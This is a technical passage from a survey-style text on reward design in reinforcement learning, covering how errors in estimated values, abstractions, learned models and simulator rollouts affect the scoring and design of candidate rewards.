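If the designer averages m shared landings before multiplying, the bias falls to 1/m of its size. *Markovian Nonconvex ADMM for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with the same problem in a different product, whose factors both came from one batch of sampled transitions. The average error shrank slightly faster than 1/m, with a fitted exponent of −1.13. Using a separate batch for each factor made the error much smaller.

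Drawing a separate next state for each factor is called double sampling. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that it increases the variance and is unnecessary when transitions are deterministic. Double sampling also requires a simulator that can repeat a step. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out that logged data do not supply two next states for the same state and action.

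The original criterion, the learner's performance after a real update, would have a similar problem even at h = 1. Performance is not a linear function of the policy's parameters, so noise in the update does not average out and biases the score. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses this kind of bias, relates it to the learning rate, the number of trajectories and the variance of the gradient estimate, and finds that it gets worse over several updates. The one-step score avoids this bias by using a linear approximation.

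### The hinge loss favours inflated rewards

ExpRD's hinge loss gives no credit for gaps larger than the true ones. A candidate may therefore lose points if the designer overestimates a true gap, but an underestimate cannot raise its score above zero. Since the score is a concave function, zero-mean noise lowers it on average, by Jensen's inequality.

The loss varies by candidate. For the robot at horizon 0, the candidate's gaps are differences between known rewards. Suppose each estimated true gap has an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.5.

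| Candidate | Exact score | Average score with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | −1.75 | −1.77 |
| Task reward shaped with the optimal state values | 0 | −0.40 |
| The same shaped reward, doubled | 0 | −0.01 |

Noise lowers the score most when the candidate's gap equals the true one, because about half of the errors then lose points. The shaped reward matches every gap exactly, so it loses the most. Doubling it leaves a margin for error. The two rewards tie under exact values, but noise clearly separates them, and the doubled one wins only because it is larger. ExpRD limits the size of rewards, which caps this effect, but a designer who optimises the noisy score would still tend to push rewards towards the limit.

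### Choosing a reward and designing one

Even when each candidate's score is unbiased, the winner's score tends to be too high, because the candidate with the highest estimate is more likely to be one whose errors happened to be favourable. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best candidate, which on average equals that candidate's true value. The winner's true value is no higher than the best candidate's, so on average the winner's estimate is at least as high as its own true value.

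The figures that Ben-Haim reproduces from Smith and Winkler's original article show how the effect grows. With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options it is too high by 1.54. The problem is smaller when the options really differ. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give a 73% chance of picking the best one and an average overestimate of 0.54. (The original article had 0.22, because of a simulation error.)

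These numbers also apply to the three-action example if the designer chooses between (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each estimated score is one of the three estimated advantages minus their average, with the difference divided by 9. With one sample per action, the designer picks the right reward 73% of the time, and the winning score is too high by 0.54/9 = 0.06 on average, while the best candidate's exact score is only 0.11.

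Longer lists make this worse, particularly when the candidates are variants of one another. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) bounds how far the highest estimate exceeds the highest true value on average. For K estimates with the same noise σ, the bound is σ√(K − 1). The excess is particularly large when the true values are nearly equal.

The bias does not change which candidate ranks first, but it matters if the designer wants to know whether the winner is good enough to use. Scoring the winner again with fresh estimates removes the bias. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) describes this method of choosing on one sample and evaluating on another, and notes that it tends to underestimate the highest true value. This happens because the chosen option is not always the best. The second estimate is still the right one for a designer who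 has already chosen, because it is unbiased for the reward that will be used.

Designing a reward by maximising the score is much more sensitive to errors than scoring a fixed list. In the proof of their convergence theorem, Devidze and colleagues show that the best reward with values between −R_max and R_max is always at one of the limits. It is +R_max if Z(s, a) ≥ 0 and −R_max otherwise, where

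Z(s, a) = π^L(a | s) · [ A^T(s, a) − A^T(s, π^L) ] − Σ_b π^L(b | s)² · [ A^T(s, b) − A^T(s, π^L) ]

For a learner that picks all actions equally often, the second term is zero, and the sign of Z depends only on whether the action is better than average. An error that changes this sign fully reverses the reward for that state and action, however close to zero Z was.

In the example, the best action gets a penalty if Â₁ falls below the average of the three estimates. Â₁ minus that average is (2Â₁ − Â₂ − Â₃)/3, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of (4 + 1 + 1)/9 = 2/3. The probability of a penalty is therefore N(−1/√(2/3)) = N(−1.22), or about 11%. The next table shows the effect of more samples, with R_max set to 1. Its last two columns give the average estimated and true scores of the designed reward.

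| Samples per action | (0, 1, 0) outranks (1, 0, 0) | Best action penalised | Estimated score of designed reward | True score of designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 11% | 0.314 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.259 | 0.219 |
| 16 | 0.2% | 1 in 2 million | 0.240 | 0.222 |
| Exact values | 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

With one sample per action, the designed reward's estimated score is 41% above the highest possible score, but its true score is 22% below it. The overestimate is more than twice as large as when the designer picked from three fixed rewards, because the optimiser fits every entry to the noise.

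Unlike with a fixed list, adding states does not help here, because each state gets its own rewards and an error in one cannot cancel an error in another. In a thousand states like this one, about 110 would penalise the best action. Requiring the reward to be simple reduces the problem. In the Room experiments, the reward had to be the same throughout each block of nine cells to make it readable. The sign for a block would therefore depend on a weighted sum of nine estimates, and independent errors would partly cancel.

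The effect of a reversed sign depends on how the learner updates. The greedy learner in the theorem drops any penalised action, and the convention that makes the theorem hold keeps dropped actions at −R_max. An early sign error on the best action would therefore remove it permanently, even if all later estimates were exact. If the designer reuses one set of estimates in every round, the learner ends up with the action with the highest estimated advantage, which is the wrong one 27% of the time in the example. A softmax learner never drops an action completely, so it can recover if the designer collects new estimates.

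### Constraints built from estimates

The invariance constraints depend on the same values as the scores, and errors can make them too loose, too strict or impossible to satisfy.

For ExpRD, Devidze and colleagues suggest using approximate versions of the target policies, the set of non-optimal actions and each state's smallest gap. If the estimated values rank a worse action above the best one, the approximate target policy takes the worse action, and the constraints then require the candidate reward function to make that action optimal. Noise also breaks ties, so one of two equally good actions will usually count as a mistake.

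A tolerance would help account for these errors. Suppose every estimated action value is within ε of the truth. An action whose estimated gap is more than 2ε is certainly worse than the one that looks best. The designer could require the candidate to rank such actions strictly below the target policy's action, and allow the others to tie with it but not beat it. Any policy that is optimal for the candidate would choose actions with a true gap of at most 4ε, and its total loss would be at most 4ε/(1 − γ). This guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 8, in a task like Room where the reward for reaching the goal is 10.

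ExpAdaRD requires each action's advantage under the candidate reward to be no greater than its advantage under the task reward. If the target policy is deterministic, the action it takes in a state has zero advantage under any reward. But if the state value is estimated separately, errors can make that action's estimated task advantage slightly negative. The constraint then requires zero to be no greater than a negative number, so no reward can satisfy it. With symmetric errors, this would happen in about half of all states. The designer can avoid it by subtracting the estimated value of the target policy's action from every action's estimated value.

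The constraints on the other actions can still be wrong. If an estimate makes a bad action look better than the target policy's action, the constraint allows the candidate to favour the bad action. Serious faults are more likely to be caught. For example, the faulty robot reward from the previous section would pass only if the estimated task advantage of leaving the dock were too high by 2.8.

In a footnote, Devidze and colleagues mention another version that replaces the task advantage with a fixed negative margin. This version requires knowing only which action the target policy takes, so errors in the sizes of the task advantages no longer matter. It makes the target policy optimal for the candidate, so it preserves the mistakes of a poor target policy. Devidze and colleagues also note that it does not guarantee that the candidate's optimal policies are optimal for the task, or that the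 task reward itself satisfies the constraint.

### When the order of actions survives

Most of these failures happen because an error changes which action looks better. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) shows that this cannot happen in a state with two actions if the error in each action value is less than half the gap between the true values. Once the errors are that small, reducing them further does not change which action is chosen.

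The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-action example, the top two actions are 1 apart, so half the gap is 0.5. A normal error with standard deviation 1 exceeds 0.5 in magnitude 62% of the time, but the two estimates are in the wrong order only 24% of the time. This is because the errors often have the same sign or widen the gap.

Farahmand extends the argument to the loss of a whole policy. Suppose the share of states whose gap is positive but no larger than t is at most c · t^ζ, where a larger ζ means fewer states with very small gaps. Let ε be the largest error in any action value. The policy that takes the action with the highest estimated value can go wrong only where the gap is at most 2ε, and there it loses at most 2ε. The share of such states is at most c(2ε)^ζ. Multiplying the two gives

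Loss ≤ C · c · (2ε)^(1+ζ)

where C accounts for the difference between the states that other policies reach and those the optimal policy visits. With ζ = 1, halving the error reduces the bound to a quarter. Farahmand illustrates the effect with value iteration on a chain of 500 states and a discount factor of 0.95. Ten sweeps cut the error in the values by about 40% and the loss of the resulting policy by about 60%.

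The theorem covers only two actions, and Farahmand leaves the extension to future work. The half-gap argument applies to any number of actions in a single state, using the gap between the best and the second best. This condition can be demanding. In the 60-state chain that Sowerby and colleagues studied, the reward for reaching the goal had an action gap of 0.0024, so guaranteeing the right order everywhere would require values accurate to within 0.0012.

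When designing a reward with the greedy learner, the advantages only need to rank the best action first in each state, because the learner ends up choosing that action. Ranking a fixed list of candidate rewards also depends on the sizes of the advantages. Suppose one candidate gives the robot 1 for moving while away, and another gives it 0.2 for staying docked. For a learner that acts at random, the exact one-step scores are 0.0156 and 0.0125, so the first candidate ranks higher. If the target policy's advantages are replaced with the random policy's and the weights stay the same, the better action in each state does not change, but the scores become 0.0069 and 0.0090, so the second candidate ranks higher.

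Methods that protect the ranking of actions from errors can distort the score. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) proposes ways of computing action values that widen the gap between the best and second-best actions in each state while preserving optimality, so that errors are less likely to change the chosen action. But unless a method widens all gaps by the same factor, it changes how much each state counts in a comparison of rewards.

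## Planning in an approximate model

A designer who cannot solve the true decision process can solve a similar one and use its values in the score. The designer can build the similar process by grouping states until it is small enough for exact planning, or by estimating the transition probabilities from data. In both cases the planning is exact but the process is slightly wrong, so the errors are systematic and more computation does not remove them.

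### Grouping similar states

Devidze and colleagues extended ExpRD to large state spaces with a state abstraction φ, which assigns each state s to a group x = φ(s). Their method has three steps. The first builds a small MDP whose states are the groups. With |x| for the number of states in group x, its transitions and rewards are averages:

T_φ(x′ | x, a) = (1/|x|) Σ_{s in x} Σ_{s′ in x′} P(s′ | s, a)

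R_φ(x, a) = (1/|x|) Σ_{s in x} R̄(s, a)

The second step finds the optimal policies of the small MDP and runs ExpRD on it. The third step gives every original state the reward of its group, R̂(s, a) = R̂_φ(φ(s), a). The agent then trains in the original environment.

The averages use the true transition probabilities of every state in the group, so abstraction reduces the computation needed for planning but doesn't help a designer who doesn't know those probabilities. With a simulator, the designer could estimate the averages by simulating one step from randomly chosen states in each group, but the small MDP would then be a learned model as well as an abstraction.

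In his thesis, Devidze gives conditions under which any policy that is optimal for the lifted reward is nearly optimal for the task. The first condition is that states in the same group behave alike. For every action, their task rewards may differ by at most ε_R, and their probabilities of reaching each group may differ by at most ε_T in total. (This total of absolute differences is called the L1 distance. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap.) *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies groupings of this kind. The optimal action values of the small MDP are then within

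ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_T R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

of the true ones, and the policy's loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times this, or

2ε_R/(1 − γ)² + γ ε_T R_max / (1 − γ)³

The thesis prints the second term at half this size, but multiplying out the previous line of its proof gives the expression above.

The second condition concerns where in a group the agent lands. When the small MDP's transition probabilities are spread evenly over the states in each group, the result must be within an L1 distance of (1 − γ)² g / (2γR_max) of the true transitions, where g is the smallest optimality gap in the small MDP. With γ = 0.95, R_max = 10 and g = 1, the limit is 0.00013. The theorem also covers only the final policy, and doesn't bound the difference in informativeness between the lifted reward and a reward designed with exact values.

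Devidze and colleagues tested the method on the line task, where position is a number between 0 and 1. The key lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and the goal between 0.9 and 1. The agent can move left, move right or pick up the key, and one action in ten is random. A move covers between 0.065 and 0.085, and the only reward is 10 for moving right in the goal region with the key. They divided the line into 20 intervals of 0.05 and split each by whether the agent has the key, which makes 40 groups. The Q-learner used a finer grid.

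The agent learned under the shaped reward and both ExpRD rewards, but not under the original reward. The shaped reward used the small MDP's optimal values. One ExpRD reward used only five groups besides the goal, while the other could use every group. The five-group reward included a large bonus for picking up the key.

The theorem can't explain this success, because the line task violates its conditions. A typical move covers one and a half intervals. A move left from the left end of an interval therefore lands two intervals back, while a move left from the right end lands only one back. As a result, two states in the same group can have an L1 distance of at least 1.8. With a distance of 1.8, the bound allows a loss of 136,800, although no value in the task exceeds 10.

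A simpler example suggests why the method can work anyway. Suppose a corridor has 50 cells in ten groups of five, each move covers one cell, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end is worth 1. With γ = 0.95, the true values in the group farthest from the goal range from 0.077 to 0.094. In the small MDP, moving right leaves a group with probability 1/5, so the agent can sometimes cross a group in one step. This gives the farthest group a value of 0.097, higher than the true value of any of its cells. But in the next group toward the goal, the estimated gap in value between moving right and moving left is 0.0109, within the true range of 0.0097 to 0.0119. The better action is the same in every cell of a group, so averaging over the group preserves it.

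Averaging seriously harms the policy when states in a group need different actions. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) grouped states whose optimal action values were within a tolerance ε. In Taxi, a small pick-up and delivery task, the number of groups and the quality of the resulting policy were fairly stable up to ε = 0.02, then both fell sharply. Beyond that point the agent could lose the information it needed to reach the goal and so receive no reward. In randomly generated MDPs, many near-optimal policies remained as the groups grew. Tasks that call for a designed reward usually resemble Taxi, with a single goal and little reward elsewhere. Grouping by optimal action values also requires knowing those values in advance, so a designer without them has to group states by something else, such as distance.

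### From transition errors to value errors

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer can fit a model P̂ to data and plan in it. The simulation lemma bounds the resulting error in the values. Take a fixed policy π and suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. The true values V and the model's values V̂ satisfy

V = R^π + γ P^π V  and  V̂ = R^π + γ P̂^π V̂

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and then adding and subtracting γ P̂^π V, gives

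V̂ − V = γ (P̂^π − P^π) V + γ P̂^π (V̂ − V)

The first term is the cost of predicting the next state wrongly. The second carries back the errors in the values of later states. Solving for the difference gives

V̂ − V = γ (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹ (P̂^π − P^π) V

Suppose the model's L1 error is at most ε for every state and action. The model then puts at most ε/2 of the probability on the wrong next states. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this changes the expected next value by at most ε/(2(1 − γ)). The same error can recur at every later step, which multiplies it by up to 1/(1 − γ):

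|V̂ − V| ≤ γ ε / (2(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0095/0.005 = 1.9, and the highest possible value is 20. An error of half a percentage point in the probabilities can therefore shift a value by almost a tenth of that maximum. The same bound holds for action values and optimal values.

Errors this large can occur. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it stays in a good state, and in reality it never leaves. With a discount factor of 0.95, the state's true value is 20. If the model includes a 0.5% chance per step of falling into a state with no further reward, the estimated value is 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.995) = 18.3, an error of 1.7.

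The values under the candidate reward are much less sensitive to model error if the score uses a short horizon. When an h-step action value includes only the immediate reward and the next one, the same error changes it by at most 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.005.

### What cancels in an advantage

An advantage compares the values of actions in the same state, so any error those values share cancels out. In the robot example, suppose the designer's model gives a docking probability of 0.70 instead of 0.75.

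| Quantity, target policy | True value | Model's value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| State value, away | 3.750 | 3.684 | −0.066 |
| Action value, staying while away | 3.000 | 2.947 | −0.053 |
| Optimality gap, staying while away | 0.750 | 0.737 | −0.013 |
| Optimality gap, leaving the dock | 2.000 | 2.053 | +0.053 |

The model underestimates the value of both actions in the away state, so four fifths of the error in the state value cancels in the gap between the two action values. At the dock, none of the error cancels because the model predicts staying there perfectly and underestimates only the value of leaving.

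In general, let e = V̂ − V be the error in the state values, and let P_a be the distribution of next states after action a in a given state. The error in the gap between actions b and a is

γ [ (P̂_b − P_b) V − (P̂_a − P_a) V ] + γ (P̂_b − P̂_a) e

The first part comes from wrong predictions of the next step and is at most 0.19 with the numbers above. The second part depends on how much e differs between the places the two actions lead to. If e is the same everywhere, this part is zero, however large e is. If the two actions lead to the same places 90% of the time, it is at most 0.95 × 0.1 × 3.8 = 0.36, because e can range from −1.9 to 1.9. If they never lead to the same places, the two parts together can reach 3.8, twice the bound for a single value. Advantages are therefore safer when the model is equally wrong about every option, but their worst-case guarantee is no better.

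Model errors also tend to affect many states at once. If a model of the four-room grid treats a wall as a doorway, every cell from which the false route looks shorter gets wrong values, and averaging over cells does not cancel these errors.

The score also uses occupancies, and taking them from the model can change the ranking of candidates. The last section compared a reward of 1 for moving while away with a reward of 0.2 for staying docked. The reward for moving has the higher exact score for a learner that acts at random. If the designer knows the occupancies and takes only the advantages from the model, the order reverses when the estimated docking probability falls below 0.54. If the occupancies also come from the model, the order reverses when the estimate rises above 0.88, because the robot in the model then spends less time away from its dock. The true probability is 0.75, so in this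 example a moderate error does not change the ranking with either method.

### How much data a model needs

With a simulator that accepts any state and action, the designer can draw n next states for each state-action pair, use the observed frequencies as P̂, and plan as if P̂ were exact. This is called the plug-in approach.

The simulation lemma is a poor guide to the n required. The L1 error of the estimated frequencies grows with the number of possible next states, but planning needs only the average value of the next state. For any fixed set of values, the error of that average does not grow with the number of states. The variation from step to step is limited as well, because the discounted variances of the steps add up to the variance of the whole return. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2012), by Azar and colleagues, showed that the total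 number of samples needed is of the order of

|S| |A| log(|S||A|/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

With this many samples, the estimates of all optimal action values are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ, for ε up to 1. Halving the error requires four times as many samples, and raising the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.95 requires 64 times as many.

Scoring requires accurate values, so this early result covers most of what a designer wants. Later research was mainly about whether the policy found in the model is also good, and how little data is needed to ensure that. *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) explains that converting a guarantee on values into one on the policy can multiply the number of samples required by 1/(1 − γ)². Azar and colleagues avoided this factor in 2013, but *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*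 (2026) notes that their result required at least on the order of |S|²|A|/(1 − γ)² samples. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, extended the optimal rate to much smaller sample sizes. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lowered the minimum further, to about |S||A|/(1 − γ), using slightly perturbed rewards or a more conservative planner. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, covered the full range of sample sizes without perturbing the rewards.

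In a later paper, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed the remaining unnecessary logarithmic factors and gave an explicit constant. With n samples per state and action, the error in every optimal action value is at most

37 · √( log(16|S||A|/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The same bound applies to the loss of any policy that is close enough to optimal in the model. They also found gaps in the original proof that no method can do better, and proved a matching lower bound for samples allocated in advance.

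For a grid with 49 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 with 95% probability takes 121 million samples per state-action pair, or 24 billion in total. The guarantee has to hold for the hardest possible MDP, and real tasks usually need far fewer samples. In the robot example, 100 trials of moving while away estimate the docking probability with a standard error of 0.043. The resulting standard errors are about 0.05 for the value of being away, 0.04 for the gap at the dock and 0.01 for the gap while away. To find out how accurate a particular model is, a designer would learn more by refitting it to resampled data and checking how much the score changes than by using the theorem.

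All these guarantees assume samples of every action in every state. Logged data may lack some of these samples, and the model's predictions for the missing actions are then guesses.

### Comparing rewards with a learned model

Wulfe and colleagues directly tested a reward comparison that uses a learned model. Their measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), modifies EPIC to avoid a problem with impossible transitions.

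EPIC removes shaping by adjusting the reward of each transition from s to s′ with averages over other transitions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are states drawn independently from a dataset. EPIC therefore needs no transition model, but it evaluates the reward function on jumps between unrelated states, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. These jumps are no problem for a hand-written formula, but a reward function learned from data was not trained on them, so its outputs for them can be arbitrary.

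DARD draws the next states from a transition model instead:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

S′ is a predicted successor of s, and S″ is a predicted successor of s′. The last term is slightly unrealistic because it pairs S′ with a successor of s′, but the states are close together. As in EPIC, the distance between two rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their adjusted values. The shaping terms cancel regardless of what the model predicts, so even with a very bad model, the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself is zero.

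Wulfe and colleagues used two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal among randomly moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They computed DARD with accurate dynamics (a constant-velocity approximation for the balls, the physics simulator for the arm) and again with neural networks trained on transitions from random actions. They then trained a policy on each reward and measured its return under the task reward. The table gives distances from the task reward on data from random actions, averaged over five runs.

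| Environment | Reward | DARD, accurate dynamics | DARD, learned dynamics | EPIC | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Task reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| | Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| | Shaped, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| | Learned by regression | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| | Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
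| Reacher | Task reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| | Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| | Shaped, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| | Learned by regression | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| | Learned from preferences | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

Replacing the accurate dynamics with learned ones hardly changed the distances. The EPIC distance between the regression reward and the task reward was large, although the regression reward produced equally good or better policies. In Reacher, this distance was even larger than the preference reward's, although the preference reward produced much worse policies. When Wulfe and colleagues also trained the regression model on randomly paired states, its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls fell to 0.014, which supports their explanation.

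These results are encouraging for learned models, but the test was easier than estimating an advantage. DARD looks only one or two steps ahead, so prediction errors accumulate little. Wulfe and colleagues give this as one reason for the close agreement. Both environments also have relatively few dimensions.

A small distance also doesn't identify the reward that trains an agent fastest. In Bouncing Balls, the task reward has a distance of zero from itself but produced the worst policy. Wulfe and colleagues also tested 128 random rewards in Reacher and found that small distances generally went with high returns, but some rewards close to the task reward gave poor results because they were sparse and the policy needed more training.

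### When model errors make rewards look alike

The learned dynamics did affect the distances in Reacher when the data came from an expert policy. The regression reward's distance from the task reward fell from 0.184 with the simulator to 0.143 with the learned model, and the preference reward's distance fell from 0.251 to 0.210. The order stayed the same, but the learned model made both rewards look closer to the task reward than they were.

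Wulfe and colleagues traced this to small prediction errors near the target. An expert keeps the arm's tip close to the target, where the reward depends mainly on whether the tip is within a threshold distance. The learned model tended to predict positions slightly too far away, clearly outside the threshold, where the reward is easier to learn and the candidates agree more. The training loss was the squared prediction error, which gives very little weight to distances near zero, so a model could have a low average error and still be wrong where the rewards differed most.

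They also describe a more serious case, in which a driving model trained on data with few collisions may never predict one. Two reward functions that differ only in how they treat collisions could then appear equivalent, unless the comparison data include some collisions. An advantage computed in such a model would have the same defect, because a dangerous action would look as good as a safe one.

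DARD failed for a different reason in Point Maze, where an agent moves through a maze in very small steps and the reward changes smoothly with position. All transitions from a given state have nearly the same reward, so subtracting the local average leaves little except noise. On random-action data, a reward learned by regression had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. With time steps five times as long, the distances fell to 0.016 and 0.006.

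Advantages are vulnerable to the same problem. When each action lasts only a moment, the agent can correct a bad choice almost at once, so the gap between the actions' values is small, but the error in the estimated values may not shrink. A designer can widen the gap by making each action last longer, as Wulfe and colleagues did in Point Maze and Reacher, but the resulting score is for a slightly different task.

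### Rewards computed inside world models

A world model learns to predict how a compressed description of the environment, usually made from images, will change. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) uses one to create rewards for tasks described in text or video, then measures how well those rewards match the true ones.

The world model first trains on recorded images and actions, without rewards. A second network converts a video-language model's representation of the task into a goal state inside the world model. A third network predicts the number of steps between two states, and the reward is the negative of the predicted number of steps to the goal. The policy then trains entirely on trajectories generated by the world model.

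Wang and colleagues compared this reward with four alternatives on seven tasks with simulated bodies. One alternative, GenRL, matches the agent's behaviour to the prompt step by step. Another, WM-CLIP, compares behaviour and prompt in the representation space of the video-language model. The remaining two change how FOUNDER and GenRL measure similarity. In the table, regret is the loss from trusting a reward's top-ranked trajectory. Precision is the share of predicted successes that were real, and recall is the share of real successes that the reward identified. The last column averages each method's results over 14 locomotion tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1.

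| Reward | Rank correlation with true reward | Regret | Precision | Recall | Policy performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOUNDER | 0.54 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GenRL | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| GenRL with predicted steps | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| FOUNDER without predicted steps | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

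Policies were better when the reward agreed more closely with the true reward, except for a near tie between WM-CLIP and GenRL. But even the best reward had a correlation of only 0.54. The figures also do not isolate the world model's errors, because each reward also depends on how the prompt is converted and how similarity is measured. For example, the two versions of FOUNDER are at opposite ends of the table, although they differ only in the similarity measure.

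Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, because training will push a policy toward behaviour that the reward wrongly rates as successful. Their failed agents learned such behaviour. One waved its arms near a light switch without turning it on, and another, trained without predicted steps, stood still when told to run.

The test used trajectories stored during policy training, so it does not show how well the same checks would work before training. The method may also fail to represent parts of a task that never appear in the recorded data. A designer who used such a world model to estimate advantages would face the same limit. The designer would also need the model's predictions to stay accurate over many steps, which these comparisons did not measure.

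## Estimating advantages with simulator rollouts

With a simulator that accepts any state and action, we can estimate advantages without a transition table or a fitted model. The rollouts follow the true dynamics, so the estimates avoid the systematic errors of an approximate model. They do have random error, which more computation reduces.

### The procedure and its sample size

To estimate the target policy's advantages in a state s, the designer takes these steps:

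1. Reset the simulator to s.
2. Force action a, then follow the target policy until the episode ends or later rewards become negligible.
3. Add up the discounted task reward along the run.
4. Repeat n times and average the returns, which gives an estimate of Q(s, a).
5. Do the same for every other action, and subtract the average of the estimates, weighted by the target policy's action probabilities.

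This is Monte Carlo estimation. The average is unbiased, except for any rewards lost by stopping early. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after 100 steps loses at most 0.95¹⁰⁰/0.05 ≈ 0.12, while values can be as high as 20.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size. If the returns are independent and lie between 0 and B, the estimate misses the true value by ε or more with probability at most

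2 exp(−2nε²/B²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = B² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

In Room, an episode pays a reward of 10 at most once, so returns lie between 0 and 10. Keeping the error below 0.5 with 95% confidence requires n = 100 × ln(40)/0.5 = 737.8, which rounds up to 738 rollouts per state-action pair. The 49-cell grid has 196 pairs, so the total is about 145,000 rollouts. For all 196 estimates to be this accurate at once with 95% confidence, each pair requires 1,794 rollouts.

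An error of 0.5 is too large to guarantee the right order of actions. Ten moves from the goal, a step in the wrong direction delays the reward by two steps. If we ignore the random moves, the advantages of the right and wrong steps differ by 10 × 0.95¹⁰ × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.58. To meet the half-gap condition, errors must be below 0.29, which takes 2,165 rollouts per pair.

These numbers are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the returns. A good policy in the grid nearly always reaches the goal, and its returns vary only with the delay. If their standard deviation is 1, about 16 rollouts give an error below 0.5 with 95% confidence.

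The one-step ExpAdaRD score needs even fewer rollouts per state, because it is an average over states. Suppose the designer samples m states and runs n rollouts per action in each. The variance of the estimated score is

σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mn)

where σ_b² is the variance of the exact contributions between states and σ_w² is the noise from one rollout per action. With a fixed budget mn, the second term stays the same and the first falls as m grows. The best plan is therefore one rollout per action in as many states as possible, unless reaching a new state is expensive. This does not hold for ExpRD's hinge loss, or for designing a reward by maximising the score, because both depend on accuracy in each state.

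### Common random numbers

An advantage depends on differences between actions, so the designer can let the actions share their luck. The variance of a difference between two returns X and Y is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The returns of independent rollouts have zero covariance. If both rollouts use the same random draws, a lucky draw tends to raise both returns, so the covariance is positive. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers.

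How much sharing random draws helps depends on which draws the rollouts share. Suppose the robot is away from its dock, and the designer compares moving now with staying for one step and then moving. The true gap between the two is 0.75. The only chance event is whether an attempt to dock succeeds. The designer could match the draws by time step, so that both rollouts use the same random number at step 3, for example, or by attempt, so that the first attempt to dock has the same outcome in both.

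| Random draws | Variance of the difference | Pairs of rollouts for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.366 | 147 |
| Matched by time step | 0.295 | 118 |
| Matched by docking attempt | 0.009 | 4 |

Matching by attempt works so well because staying only delays the same sequence of outcomes by one step, so the return after staying is always 0.8 times the other return. Matching by time step loses this fixed ratio because the robot's first attempt comes at a different step in each rollout.

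*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the general problem with taking all draws from one random number generator, as many simulators do. Once the two runs differ in a single event, later events can receive different numbers even if the runs started from the same seed. Computing each draw from a label for the event it decides avoids this. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, uses such labels for a language model that operates software tools. Each label consists of the tool, the resource and the number of times the model has used that combination.

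Sharing draws can also fail to reduce variance. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds lower variance when the paired outcomes are positively correlated and no gain when they are uncorrelated. The formula above gives a higher variance when the correlation is negative. *DC-Ada* (2026) describes positive covariance as typical when the two runs remain similar. Runs are more likely to remain similar if they differ in one action than if they follow different policies.

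For the one-step score, the benefit extends to any number of actions. If the returns of all actions in a state have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of that state's contribution is 1 − ρ times what it would be if the returns were independent, because the score's coefficients in each state add up to zero.

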